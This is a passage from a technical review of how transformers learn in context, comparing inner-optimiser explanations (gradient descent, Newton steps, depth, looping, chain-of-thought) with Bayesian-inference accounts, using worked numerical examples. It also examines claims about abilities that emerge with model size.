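However, the stored correction can fail when a new prompt's curvature differs from the curvature in training. Suppose a direction had a curvature of 0.01 throughout training, so the weights scale up its steps by a factor of 100. If its curvature in a new prompt is 0.03, each layer multiplies the error by 1 − 3, or −2, and 12 layers multiply it by 4,096. When Bordelon and colleagues tested trained models on inputs whose steep and flat directions they had gradually rotated, the loss rose with the rotation at every depth.

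In the last setting, the steep and flat directions change at random from prompt to prompt. The weights can't store a correction for directions that keep changing, so training produces plain gradient descent with a single step size. In this setting, more depth helps at any prompt length. This setting is probably the closest to language, where the distinctions that matter also differ from prompt to prompt, but this work includes no measurements of the equivalent curvatures for ordinary text.

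For the last setting they also derived a scaling law, in which width and depth have separate terms. Rank the directions from steepest to flattest, and suppose the curvature of the k-th falls as 1/k^ν. Suppose also that the part of the answer that depends on directions beyond the k-th falls as 1/k^(νβ). The loss is then approximately

a/t^(β/(2+β)) + b/N^(νβ) + c/L^β + d/P^(νβ)

where t is training time, N is width, L is depth, P is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, c and d are constants.

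The exponents for width and depth follow from the earlier argument. A model of width N can represent N directions and misses the rest, which contribute about 1/N^(νβ). A model with L layers deals with the roughly L^(1/ν) directions whose curvature is above about 1/L. Substituting L^(1/ν) for k in 1/k^(νβ) gives 1/L^β.

If a model grows only in width or only in depth, the term for the other dimension eventually dominates and progress stops. For a given amount of computation, the best depth grows in proportion to N^ν. With ν = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, doubling the width halves the width term, but the depth has to quadruple to halve the depth term.

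The depth exponent stayed the same when each layer had its own weights, and also when the key, query and value matrices were trained separately. Softmax models also improved with depth, although the theory doesn't cover them. Width is the least realistic part of the theoretical model, because a fixed projection discards some of the input directions, whereas a language model learns which features to keep. The theoretical model also has no feedforward blocks.

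### Running the same layer again

The law above assumes that the layers correct only the targets and leave the inputs unchanged, so it may overstate the value of depth. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) asked how many linear-attention layers a transformer needs to solve every regression problem up to a given condition number, κ. This is the steepest curvature divided by the flattest, so κ is 100 in the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01.

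Plain gradient descent needs about κ steps, where κ is the condition number. If each layer has its own well-chosen step size, about √κ layers are enough, and no model that leaves the inputs unchanged can do better. If the layers can also change the inputs, the minimum drops to about log κ layers, which the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues achieves. For κ = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 steps for plain gradient descent, 100 layers with tuned step sizes, and 9 layers if the inputs can change. The trained transformers in the previous section changed their inputs and behaved more like Newton's method, so Bordelon and colleagues' depth term may describe a slower optimiser than the one training produces.

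Plain gradient descent repeats the same operation, so it doesn't need different weights in every layer. A looped transformer applies one layer, or one block of layers, repeatedly. This adds steps without adding parameters, though the two normally grow together. In experiments with ten-component inputs and condition numbers up to 2, 4 and 8, Gatmiry and colleagues found that models needed more layers for wider ranges of condition numbers, and that a looped model with L passes did nearly as well as a model with L separate layers. If language models contain an iterative optimiser, running the same layers more times should improve their few-shot learning. Bordelon and colleagues cite work in which more depth or more looping helped with Sudoku and maths problems, though many kinds of step-by-step computation would benefit in the same way.

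Training can also find the looped solution. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved that the best weights for a looped linear transformer perform several steps of gradient descent, with a correction for the usual curvature. They also proved that idealised training comes close to these weights when inputs vary equally in all directions. But Huang, Wang and Lee point out that the guarantee on the final loss was no better than what a single step achieves, a gap that their own analysis closed.

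Giving each layer its own weights can make a model less reliable on new kinds of prompts. Suppose every training prompt has a curvature of either 1 or 8 in all directions. A two-layer model can use a step size of 1 in one layer and 1/8 in the other, which removes the error completely in both cases. On a new prompt with a curvature of 4, the layers multiply the error by −3 and 0.5, so its size grows by half. A looped model repeats the same layer, so it has to use the same step size twice. With a step size of 0.2, it leaves 64% of the error at a curvature of 1 and 36% at 8, but only 4% at 4. Gatmiry and colleagues proved that for some training distributions this weakness of separate weights grows exponentially with depth, while looped models avoid it if their training included enough high-curvature prompts. They also showed that, among models that change only the targets, only looped ones can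 improve with each added layer on every kind of input. The predictions of an ordinary deep model may therefore get worse partway through the layers, even if the model is running an optimiser.

### Writing the steps out

A model can also take extra steps by generating text, because each new token requires another forward pass. Huang, Wang and Lee had a one-layer linear transformer write its current estimate of the weights as a new token, add it to the prompt and run again. On the doubling prompt, such a model would write 0.933, then 1.431, then 1.697. Without the intermediate tokens, one layer can do no better than a single gradient step. With 20 examples of ten components each, that leaves 35% of the error. With ten written steps the error came close to zero, and it kept falling up to 40 steps, so in this setting generated text can substitute for extra layers.

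The model was trained on correct intermediate estimates. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) trained a similar model to give its estimate in a single step, and let it write intermediate estimates only at test time. Its estimates still improved with more steps. Each step resembled a step of Newton's method, but corrected for the typical curvature in training instead of the actual curvature in the prompt.

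They measure a task's hardness as the sum of the curvatures divided by the smallest one. Harder tasks need longer chains. For a model trained on prompts of 100 examples, their bound on the squared error falls by 99% with each step if the hardness is 10, but by only 17% if it is 1,000. Extra steps make predictions worse if the test prompts depend on directions that were rare in training, for the same reason that stored corrections are brittle. This also happened in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 design.

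Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, found that long chains can be harmful even when the test prompts resemble the training ones. If the model has trained on too few tasks, it learns a slightly wrong step, and repeating that step amplifies the mistake, so the error falls at first and then rises. Above a critical number of training tasks, more steps always help. The error then falls to zero if there are more examples than components, or to a fixed floor if there are fewer. Without noise, their formula gives a critical number of 3.5 training tasks per component when there are twice as many examples as components, and 2 when there are three times as many. Just below the critical number, chains can be long before they start to do harm. Softmax models showed the same patterns over 20 steps, but improved more slowly.

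The evidence from an actual language model is much weaker. Javanmard and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, one on greatest common divisors and one on polynomial roots, then tested the copies and the original on greatest common divisors. With short chains of reasoning, the original scored 30%, the copy trained on divisors 75% and the copy trained on polynomials 29%. With longer chains, they scored 27%, 38% and 21%. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning helps after relevant training and hurts after irrelevant training. But each model determined the length of its own chains and presumably wrote more on harder questions, so the comparison doesn't show how extra steps would affect the answer to the same question. Relevant training also raised scores much more with short chains than with long ones.

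If written steps can replace depth, they should help shallow models most, because those models can take the fewest steps internally. Wei and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2022, when chain-of-thought prompting did not help models below roughly 100 billion parameters. Takanami and Pehlevan's result suggests a possible reason, which is that repeating a step helps only if the model performs it accurately. Small models may have been unable to do even one step of a word problem reliably. This may well be right, but it explains the threshold by how well the model learned the step in training rather than by how many steps it can take.

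### Could a new ability appear suddenly?

An optimiser that takes plain gradient steps improves too gradually to produce a sudden ability. In the direction with curvature 0.01, it removes 10% of the error after about 11 steps and 90% after 229. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 22 times the depth, but the largest GPT-3 is only eight times as deep as the smallest. When a task depends on many directions of different curvature, their contributions combine into the smooth power law above. All-or-nothing scoring can still make smooth gains look abrupt, but it can do so whatever mechanism produces the gains.

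A second-order optimiser could improve more abruptly. It would go from 10% to 90% in four or five iterations. Fu and colleagues found that a single layer can advance the prediction by about three iterations, so an ability could appear within two layers. But it would appear too early. Their 12-layer model already did the equivalent of 21 Newton iterations, enough to handle directions a thousand times flatter than the steepest. That leaves little for the other 84 layers of a large model to improve, at least in linear regression. If the optimiser is slow, gains should be gradual, and if it is fast, they should be mostly complete in small models. Neither case gives a reason to expect a jump at a hundred billion parameters. A language model also needs layers for other work, such as interpreting the prompt and building features. That work could delay the gains, but it would then determine when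 they arrive.

Performance on a task could also improve abruptly if the task depends on one feature that smaller models lack and a larger model learns in pretraining. Pretraining would then have caused the jump, and the inner optimiser would only have used the new feature.

Takanami and Pehlevan's boundary is a phase transition, but it depends on the number of training tasks, not on the size of the model. It is sharp only for very long chains. At any fixed number of steps, the error changes smoothly as training tasks are added. Still, a small improvement in training could make a large difference to a model that reasons for many steps, which is the closest any of these results comes to a sudden new ability. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes another threshold. When prompts contain 15 or more examples, the best weights for a two-layer looped model with two-component inputs start to rotate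 the gradient as well as rescale it. This changes the form of the solution as prompts get longer, but it is not a jump in performance.

*Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (Mehta and Gupta, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that in-context learning emerges in sharp transitions at critical model sizes. The paper assumes that tasks are smooth, distinct from one another and built up in a hierarchy, that the model is wide enough for the prompt and deep enough for the hierarchy, and that training is well behaved. Under these assumptions, its main theorem bounds the error by a sum of power laws in model size, training data and prompt length. This bound is smooth, so it gives no reason to expect a jump in the true error, though it doesn't rule one out.

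The transition comes in a separate proposition, in which the probability of in-context learning follows an S-shaped curve in the number of parameters, centred on a critical size proportional to (kh)^(2(h+1)), where k is the number of examples. The paper doesn't prove this proposition or derive the steepness of the curve, which determines whether the transition is sharp.

Their experiments don't fill the gap. They define emergence as the size at which the error first falls significantly below that of random guessing. Any smoothly falling error will do this at some size, and running more tests would make that size smaller. The measured sizes also don't fit the formula. For linear regression h is 0, so the formula gives a critical size of zero, but they measured 80,000 parameters. Between decision trees of depth 2 and depth 4, the formula predicts that the critical size grows by a factor of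 about 160 million, but they measured a factor of 50, from 300,000 parameters to 15 million.

Other parts of the paper are inconsistent too. Except for linear regression, the "theoretical" exponents that the measurements are supposed to confirm don't follow from the theorem's formula. For trees of depth 2, the formula gives 0.17, but the paper lists 0.33. The comparison of deep and wide models includes widths up to 500,000, although the paper describes experiments only up to 1,024. So neither the derivation nor the data supports the claim of sharp transitions.

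## What should improve with size if in-context learning is Bayesian inference?

Bayes' theorem has no term for model size, so two ideal Bayesian learners with the same training data and prompt give the same answer, however many parameters they have. If in-context learning is Bayesian inference, then larger models can be better at it only because smaller ones fall short of the ideal. A small model may never have learned the task that the examples show. It may have learned the task but distinguish it poorly from similar tasks, so that each example counts for less than it should. Or it may have learned all it needs and still combine the evidence inaccurately. An inner optimiser that takes one step per layer takes more steps in a deeper model, but the Bayesian hypothesis needs a further assumption about which of these shortfalls shrinks with size.

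### Documents with hidden concepts

Xie and colleagues model how text is generated rather than how a transformer works. They assume each document has a hidden concept, which determines what kinds of words tend to follow one another. For example, biographies in an encyclopedia typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Different words follow the same name in a biography and in a news report, so a language model has to infer the concept from the words so far to predict the next word well. Pretraining therefore rewards this kind of inference even if no training document looks like a few-shot prompt.

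An ideal learner's prediction is a weighted average over the possible concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The last factor, the concept's posterior weight, is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of the whole prompt under that concept.

Examples select a concept because their probabilities multiply. Suppose "German" is four times as likely to follow "Albert Einstein was" when names lead to nationalities as when they lead to occupations, and that the ratio is the same for every other example. Two examples then multiply the odds in favour of nationalities by 16, and five multiply them by 1,024. In general, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. Here r is −ln 4, or −1.39. As long as r stays below zero, the wrong concept's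 weight shrinks exponentially, and the weighted average approaches the right concept's prediction.

Most of the work in the proof goes into the unnatural form of prompts. Biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such a jump is improbable under any concept, but it may be less improbable under a wrong one, and then every line break counts as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still wins if, for every rival concept,

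Σⱼ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the evidence in one example. KLⱼ is the average log ratio of the probability that the right concept gives the j-th token to the probability that the rival gives it. The right side is the most misleading evidence that can come from the join between two examples, with one term for the delimiter (such as a line break) and one for the start of the next example. If each token carries 0.5 units of evidence and a join can contribute at most 2 units of misleading evidence, an example of five tokens meets the condition because it carries 2.5 units, while an example of three tokens carries only 1.5 and does not.

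Longer examples can repair a failure of this condition, but more examples can't, because they also add more joins. Any rival that the examples cannot rule out must make predictions fairly close to the right ones, and the bound on the extra error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of length on GPT-3 with short passages from LAMBADA, a text-completion test. Five short examples gave an accuracy of 69.8%, and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%. Using the same short examples twice gave 69.6%, so the gain did not come from the longer prompt. The gain is in the predicted direction, but it is less than one percentage point.

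The theory makes two strong assumptions. The prompt's concept must be one of those in the training data, and the model must have learned the training distribution perfectly. Because of the second assumption, the theory cannot predict any effect of model size.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC to see what imperfect networks do. Each token stands for one property of one entity, as "German" stands for Einstein's nationality. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, and the property changes. The concept is a table of the probabilities that one property follows another. GINC has five equally common concepts and 1,000 training documents of about 10,000 tokens each. A test prompt contains up to 64 short examples from a single concept, and the model has to predict the last token of one more example.

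The table shows accuracy, in per cent, with 64 examples of ten tokens each. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because fewer combinations of entity and property share a token. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary.

| Vocabulary | Transformer, 4 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | LSTM, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 60.2 | 81.2 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
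| 100 tokens | 67.4 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 95.8 |
| 150 tokens | 92.8 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 99.2 |

With the smallest vocabulary, accuracy rose from 81.2% with 12 layers to 84.7% with 16, although both models had a pretraining loss of 1.33. This is the main evidence that size can improve in-context learning without improving ordinary prediction, but it is not strong, because the 95% intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap and there was no gain with the largest vocabulary. The LSTM, with about as many parameters as the smallest transformer, did best throughout, perhaps because, as Xie and colleagues suggest, its design resembles the process that generated the data. If so, how close a network comes to the ideal predictor depends on how well its architecture suits the task as well as on its size.

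The much larger difference between 4 and 12 layers is partly due to too little training. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, repeated the training and found that the smaller models had not finished learning. Xie and colleagues had trained transformers of all sizes for the same number of passes through the data. When Arora and colleagues did the same, a 4-layer model ended with a loss of 1.355 and a 16-layer model with 1.332. When they instead gave every model the same amount of computation (20 passes for 4 layers and 5 for 16), the losses were 1.333 and 1.330.

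One effect of size remained. Models with one and two layers did not learn in context on this task, even with 80 and 40 passes, while models with three or more layers did. This is a small-scale case of an ability that appears with size while pretraining loss barely changes, since the loss was 1.348 with two layers and 1.341 with three. But every language model of practical interest has far more than three layers, so this threshold can't explain abilities that appear at billions of parameters.

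Xie and colleagues also found that in-context learning disappeared when all training documents came from a single concept or when the transitions between tokens were random. A model trained on the original five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones. The Bayesian hypothesis predicts this failure for a learner with a fixed list of tasks, since a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero after any number of examples. This prediction is also a problem for the hypothesis, because language models can follow examples of tasks that are very unlikely to be in their training data.

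### How a smooth gain can produce a jump

Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian hypothesis into a formula for how performance improves with the number of examples. In its simplest form it distinguishes the right task from all the others:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here p(n) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer after n examples. The right task has prior ρ⁺ and gives correct answers probability P⁺. The other tasks together have prior ρ⁻ and give those answers probability P⁻. The efficiency K is the number of Bayesian updates that each example counts as, so at K = 0.5 two examples make one update. Arora and colleagues added K because examples consist of several tokens and differ in how informative they are.

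Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.001, P⁺ is 0.8 and P⁻ is 0.2, so each full update multiplies the odds by 4. With an efficiency of 1, four examples multiply the odds by 4⁴, or 256, which raises the posterior to 0.20. With an efficiency of 0.5 the factor is 4², or 16, and with 1.5 it is 4⁶, or 4,096.

| Posterior of the right task | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
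| Efficiency 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Efficiency 1 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Efficiency 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the four-example column, the probability of the correct answer goes from 21% to 32% to 68%. If efficiency rose steadily with size, the probability on a four-shot test would stay near the no-example level of 20% for small models, then climb steeply as models grew. This jump is already present in the probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring does not cause it. The larger model only makes better use of each example and needs no new knowledge of the task.

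If this explanation is right, longer prompts should make up for smaller size, which is easy to check. A model with an efficiency of 0.5 reaches the same posterior after 12 examples as a model with an efficiency of 1.5 reaches after four. If a small model still fails after hundreds of examples, slow identification of the task doesn't explain the failure.

This could explain emergence in language models only if efficiency rose with size, and there is little evidence that it does. On GINC, Arora and colleagues found that efficiency increased with the length of the examples, and that it increased more in larger models. Their values for real language models come from two versions of one model with 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether efficiency rises with size. A higher prior would have a similar effect to higher efficiency. If the prior were 0.01, four examples at an efficiency of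 1 would give a posterior of 0.72. But an ideal learner takes its prior from the training data, which can be the same for a small model and a large one.

The explanation also covers only failures to recognise the task. Once the posterior is close to 1, the score depends on P⁺, which reflects how well the model can do the task. When GPT-3 failed to carry a one, it had evidently recognised addition but did it badly, and using the examples more efficiently would not fix that.

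The Bayesian formula fits well, but so do non-Bayesian ones. Arora and colleagues compared it with a power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. On GINC, all four had a typical error between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average value. When the researchers fitted the curves to only the first 5% of the examples and extrapolated to the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate, with an error of 4.9%, followed by the power law with 6.2%.

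The Bayesian law's advantage did not hold in every comparison. With the first 10% of the examples, the power law was slightly better on average, at 4.2% against 4.4%. The advantage also depends on a simplification that reduces the number of quantities to fit. The full version of the Bayesian law, with a separate likelihood for every pair of tasks, had the worst extrapolation error of all, 18.2%. On seven language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four curves lay between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

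The fits on GINC did better on a further check, giving the five concepts roughly equal priors, as in the training data. Because the other curves fit equally well, Arora and colleagues conclude only that language models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference. A more direct test than fitting curves is to check whether a model's successive predictions are coherent with one another, as Bayes' theorem requires.

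### The part of the error that size can reduce

Even an ideal model will make some errors when the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Suppose the rule is either y = x or y = x², with equal probability, and the only example is (1, 1), which fits both. For a query of 4, the answer is either 4 or 16. The average, 10, is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error, which is 36. A model that predicts 12 has an expected squared error of 40. The extra 4 is the square of the difference between 12 and the best prediction, 10. A better model can remove this 4, but removing the 36 requires more information, such as a second example, (2, 4), which rules out y = x.

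Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) build their theory on this split in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, calling the avoidable part the Bayes gap and the unavoidable part the posterior variance. The posterior variance depends on the tasks and the prompt but not on the model, so increasing model size can reduce only the Bayes gap. With a fixed number of examples, error should therefore level off at a floor as models grow, and only longer prompts should lower that floor.

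For a simplified transformer that gives equal attention to every example, they prove an upper bound on the gap. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the model has learned, N is the number of training prompts and p is their length. The number d is one more than the number of input components, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the prompt.

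The first term falls as the model gets more features, but more slowly when the inputs have more components. With α = 1, doubling the features halves this term if the input has one component, but halving it takes 32 times as many features if the input has nine. The second term rises with the number of features, so a bigger model needs more training data to benefit. Both terms change smoothly, with no sign of a threshold.

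Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the true type on average. The remaining difficulty is learning the particular task within that type, such as the weights in a linear regression. They infer that few-shot tests mainly measure whether a model can identify the type of task, and that tests with long prompts measure how well it learns the particular task. This fits the jump example, where the outcome depended entirely on identifying the type of task.

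The experiments used GPT-2-style transformers trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks simple enough for the exact Bayesian answer to be computed. After sufficient training, the transformer's error closely followed that of the exact answer. Within a few examples, it approached the error of a learner that knows the type of task in advance. The gap shrank as the training prompts became longer or more numerous. But the experiments varied the training data and not the size of the model, so they did not test the first term of the bound.

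The split applies to any predictor, because the Bayesian answer is by definition the one with the lowest average error. So, despite the paper's title, none of this shows that transformers work by Bayesian inference. An inner optimiser also has a Bayes gap, and training would shrink it in the same way.

### Depth as a series of questions

One way to shrink the gap is to use earlier evidence to decide what to look for next. A player of twenty questions does better by hearing each answer before choosing the next question than by writing down all the questions in advance. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, propose that depth gives a transformer the same advantage. Each layer pools information from all the examples into a small set of numbers. In a deep model, what each layer measures can depend on the results from earlier layers, whereas a one-layer model's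 measurements must all be fixed in advance.

To separate this advantage from capacity, they fixed the total amount of information that a model could pool from the examples. They could then compare eight layers that pool one number each with one layer that pools eight. The task was linear regression with very long prompts and inputs that vary equally in all directions, and they varied the prior over the hidden weights.

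If the weights come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), depth doesn't help. The result of a measurement changes the best estimate of the weights, but not how much uncertainty remains. The best next measurement is therefore the same whatever the result, so the model gains nothing by making its measurements one at a time. This agrees with Bordelon and colleagues' finding that one layer is enough when prompts are long and inputs vary equally in every direction.

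Depth does help if the possible tasks form a tree. Raj and Reddy used a tree with eight levels of forks, where each of the 256 paths from the root to a leaf is one possible set of weights. The number for a fork matters only if the task's path goes through it. The result at the first fork determines which of the two forks at the next level a deep model needs to measure, so the model can follow the path for four levels with four measurements. Measuring every fork on those levels separately would take 15.

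A one-layer model can do better than that by measuring all the forks of a level together, but forks off the path dilute the signal. With the noise in the example, theory predicts that combined measurements can resolve about three levels, and successive measurements between five and six.

The trained models largely behaved as predicted. With a Gaussian prior, deep and one-layer models had about the same error. With the tree prior, the one-layer model did as well as the best fixed set of measurements that the researchers could find. The deep model did better than that, but not as well as their step-by-step strategy. The researchers then took an eight-layer model and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the keys, which determine what each layer measures, with keys from a prompt for a different task. The error rose sharply when the replacement started in an early layer and the two tasks' paths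 separated near the root. It did not rise when the tasks were close together in the tree or the replacement started late. This is good evidence that later measurements depend on the results of earlier ones.

Unlike ordinary transformers, their main architecture keeps the examples separate from the evolving summary of the task. But the intervention had a similar effect in a conventional linear-attention transformer, and depth also helped softmax models.

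An optimiser needs depth when the prompt's inputs have flat directions, whereas a Bayesian learner needs it when the possible tasks form a hierarchy. Language tasks probably form a rough hierarchy. A model might first narrow the task to translation, then to translation into French, and then to formal French. But this narrowing needs few layers. If every layer halved the number of possible tasks, 20 layers could pick out one task in a million, and real layers each pool much more than one number. Most of the gain from depth should therefore come in fairly shallow models, as with a second-order optimiser.

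### Tasks that the training data do not contain

Models trained on GINC may fail on new concepts because its data is less rich than natural language, in which familiar parts can be combined into new tasks. A model that has seen lists and sentences about the capitals of countries has the parts for a prompt that lists countries with their capitals, even if no training document contains such a list. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue that in-context learning depends on recombining such parts. Their ideal learner still infers what process generated the prompt, as a Bayesian would, but it chooses from an open-ended set of combinations instead of a fixed list.

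Every combination has a description length, which is the number of parts in the grammatical tree that generates it. The prior falls at most exponentially with this length. Their main theorem limits the total number of mistakes that the ideal learner makes as the prompt grows from one example to n. The limit is proportional to

Rₙ + D

where D is the description length of the task and Rₙ is the additional length needed to express n repetitions of it. If the grammar contains something like a loop or a list, Rₙ stays small, and the error rate falls towards zero as examples accumulate.

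A simplified case shows why the number of mistakes has a limit. Suppose each possible task gives one definite answer to every question. Whenever the learner's preferred answer is wrong, the tasks that predicted the correct answer had at most half of the total weight, and the other tasks are ruled out. The true task's share of the weight therefore at least doubles with each mistake. If its prior is 0.001, its share can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. If each part of a task has a probability of 1/10, a three-part task has a prior of 0.001 and a six-part task has a prior of one in a million. The learner makes at most 19 mistakes on the six-part task, so complex tasks need more examples, but not vastly more.

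To test this, Hahn and Goyal created a small world of 30 objects and 10 functions, each of which assigns one object to another. They trained transformers with 2 to 12 layers on documents from this world. Some training sets followed earlier work, including one with five concepts modelled on GINC, and another was generated by short random programs with loops, variables and conditions. The test tasks included applying a function, finding an object that satisfies several conditions, and deciding which of two relations holds between a pair.

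The largest model failed on these tasks when trained on the five-concept data, but when trained on the program data it did better than chance on every group of tasks and almost perfectly on the simple ones. Removing loops or variables from the programs made in-context learning impossible. Removing all training documents that contained a valid test prompt left the results much the same, so the models had not simply memorised the tests.

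They also kept two of the functions from appearing in the same training program. On most tasks that combined conditions, the models did almost as well with this pair as with others. But even the largest model failed when it had to apply one of the two functions to the result of the other. It succeeded if the examples included the intermediate result, and the two-layer model also succeeded if that result came before the answer. Among language models, however, chain-of-thought prompting helped only very large ones. The difference may be that each step was easy here, since the training data were full of the same ten functions.

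In Hahn and Goyal's experiments, larger models gained little on tasks with few conditions, where accuracy was already high, but a lot on tasks with many. The theorem does not predict this, because it describes an ideal learner that has no size. But we would expect it if small models approximate the ideal learner well only for tasks with short descriptions. Models would then gain simpler abilities before more complex ones as they get larger.

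Some abilities also appeared suddenly during training. Accuracy stayed at chance, rose steeply and then levelled off, while the pretraining loss fell continuously. In a three-layer model, many of these jumps came at about the same time as a probe suddenly became much better at recovering the relations between neighbouring tokens from the model's activations. This suggests that the models needed an internal representation of those relations before they could infer the tasks. If so, the jumps came from learning a new feature, and an inner optimiser could improve suddenly for the same reason.

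Recombination answers the objection about new tasks, but it makes the Bayesian hypothesis harder to distinguish from a learning algorithm. When the list of concepts was fixed, failure on anything new was a clear sign of Bayesian recognition. With an open-ended set, the learner can eventually acquire any rule that its operations can express, as we would also expect of a learning algorithm. The two explanations still differ on which rules should be easy to learn and what should happen when a prompt departs from the training prior.

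### A Bayesian account of emergence

Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, applies the Bayesian hypothesis to emergent abilities. In this theory, people write every message to convey an intention, and a message is useful only if readers can usually recover the intention from it. Only a few of the possible pairs of message and intention are therefore likely. Jiang argues that a model that knows exactly how probable every text is can exploit this without representing intentions explicitly, and continues a prompt as someone with the intention behind it would.

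The theory covers zero-shot prompts as well as few-shot ones, because an instruction also conveys an intention. In the efficiency example, by contrast, nothing could improve without examples. A prompt's ambiguity is the probability that its intention is something other than the obvious one. Jiang derives a bound on the model's error that multiplies the ambiguities of the instruction, the examples and the query, so the bound shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

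Multiplying the ambiguities of separate messages can understate the ambiguity that remains. Suppose two intentions are equally common, and each of two independent messages would alone make the right one 70% likely. The product of the ambiguities is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. With more such messages, the ambiguity still shrinks exponentially, but more slowly than the product does.

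Jiang's results hold exactly for a sufficiently large model with unlimited training data, whose probabilities match those of the language. In a small model, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large and the theory does not apply. In Jiang's account, the mismatch shrinks as the model and its training data grow, until it is small enough for the abilities to appear, and further growth strengthens them.

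This explains why a very good model of text should have such abilities, but not why any of them should appear at one size and not another. Jiang does not derive how small the mismatch has to be for a given ability, or how quickly it falls as the number of parameters grows. The simulations don't show this either. They used a three-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters and an artificial language with six intentions, and varied the amount of training data, the length of the context and the ambiguity of the language. The mismatch fell quickly as training data increased, and adding messages to the prompt reduced the error when the language was ambiguous. Both results support the theory's account of data and examples, but finding a threshold in model size would require comparing models of different sizes.

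## Where do the two hypotheses predict different behaviour?

A model can satisfy both hypotheses at once, because gradient descent is a procedure and Bayesian inference specifies the answer a procedure should reach, given a prior. In the earlier doubling prompt, the pairs were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). A Bayesian who expects the weight to come from a standard normal distribution, and the noise in the targets to have a variance of 1, estimates the weight as 28/(14 + 1), or about 1.87. Starting from zero, four gradient steps of size 0.1 give 1.84, and a single step of size 0.2 gives exactly 28/15. Nobody could tell from these predictions alone which calculation had produced them.

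The answers agree because starting at zero and stopping early keeps the weight small, as does a prior centred on zero. But a fixed number of steps of fixed size can't match the effect of the prior on every prompt. If the prompt is the pair (1, 2) repeated three times, the Bayesian estimate is 6/4, or 1.5, while four steps of size 0.1 reach only 0.69, because smaller inputs make the loss less steep. Varied prompts can therefore distinguish plain gradient descent from Bayesian estimation. An optimiser that corrects for curvature, as the trained models described earlier did, is much harder to distinguish.

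*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) proposes that small transformers resemble gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their capacity allows. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) summarises the implication that larger transformers look more Bayesian because they can take more gradient steps.

More steps of plain gradient descent do not always lead to the Bayesian answer. In the doubling example, a fifth step takes the weight to 1.91, past the Bayesian answer of 1.87, and further steps take it towards 2, the least-squares answer. To settle at 1.87, the optimiser needs a penalty on large weights that suits the prior and the noise. The larger models of Akyürek and colleagues behaved as if they had such a penalty. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) notes that the gradient-descent constructions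 show what transformers can compute, but do not test whether the resulting inference is quantitatively Bayesian.

### A short list of tasks

The two hypotheses predict clearly different behaviour when training contains only a few tasks. Suppose every training prompt followed either y = x or y = 2.5x, with equal frequency, and the model then gets the doubling prompt. With a weight of 1, the squared errors on the three pairs add up to 14. With a weight of 2.5, they add up to 3.5. If the noise variance is again 1, a weight of 2.5 is exp((14 − 3.5)/2), or about 190, times as likely as a weight of 1. A Bayesian whose prior contains only these two tasks estimates the weight as 2.49 and predicts 9.97 for a query of 4, when the correct answer is 8. A general regression learner estimates a weight near 2. More examples only move the Bayesian's estimate closer to 2.5.

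This example distinguishes between two sets of possible tasks, not two procedures. A Bayesian with a normal prior would also stay near 2, and an optimiser could reach 2.49 if its temporary model had one weight for each stored task. Bayes' theorem here multiplies each task's weight by an exponential of its negative loss, which is the same operation as a standard optimisation method called exponentiated gradient descent. So success on new tasks is evidence against a Bayesian with a short list of tasks, but not yet evidence for an inner optimiser.

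### The task-diversity threshold

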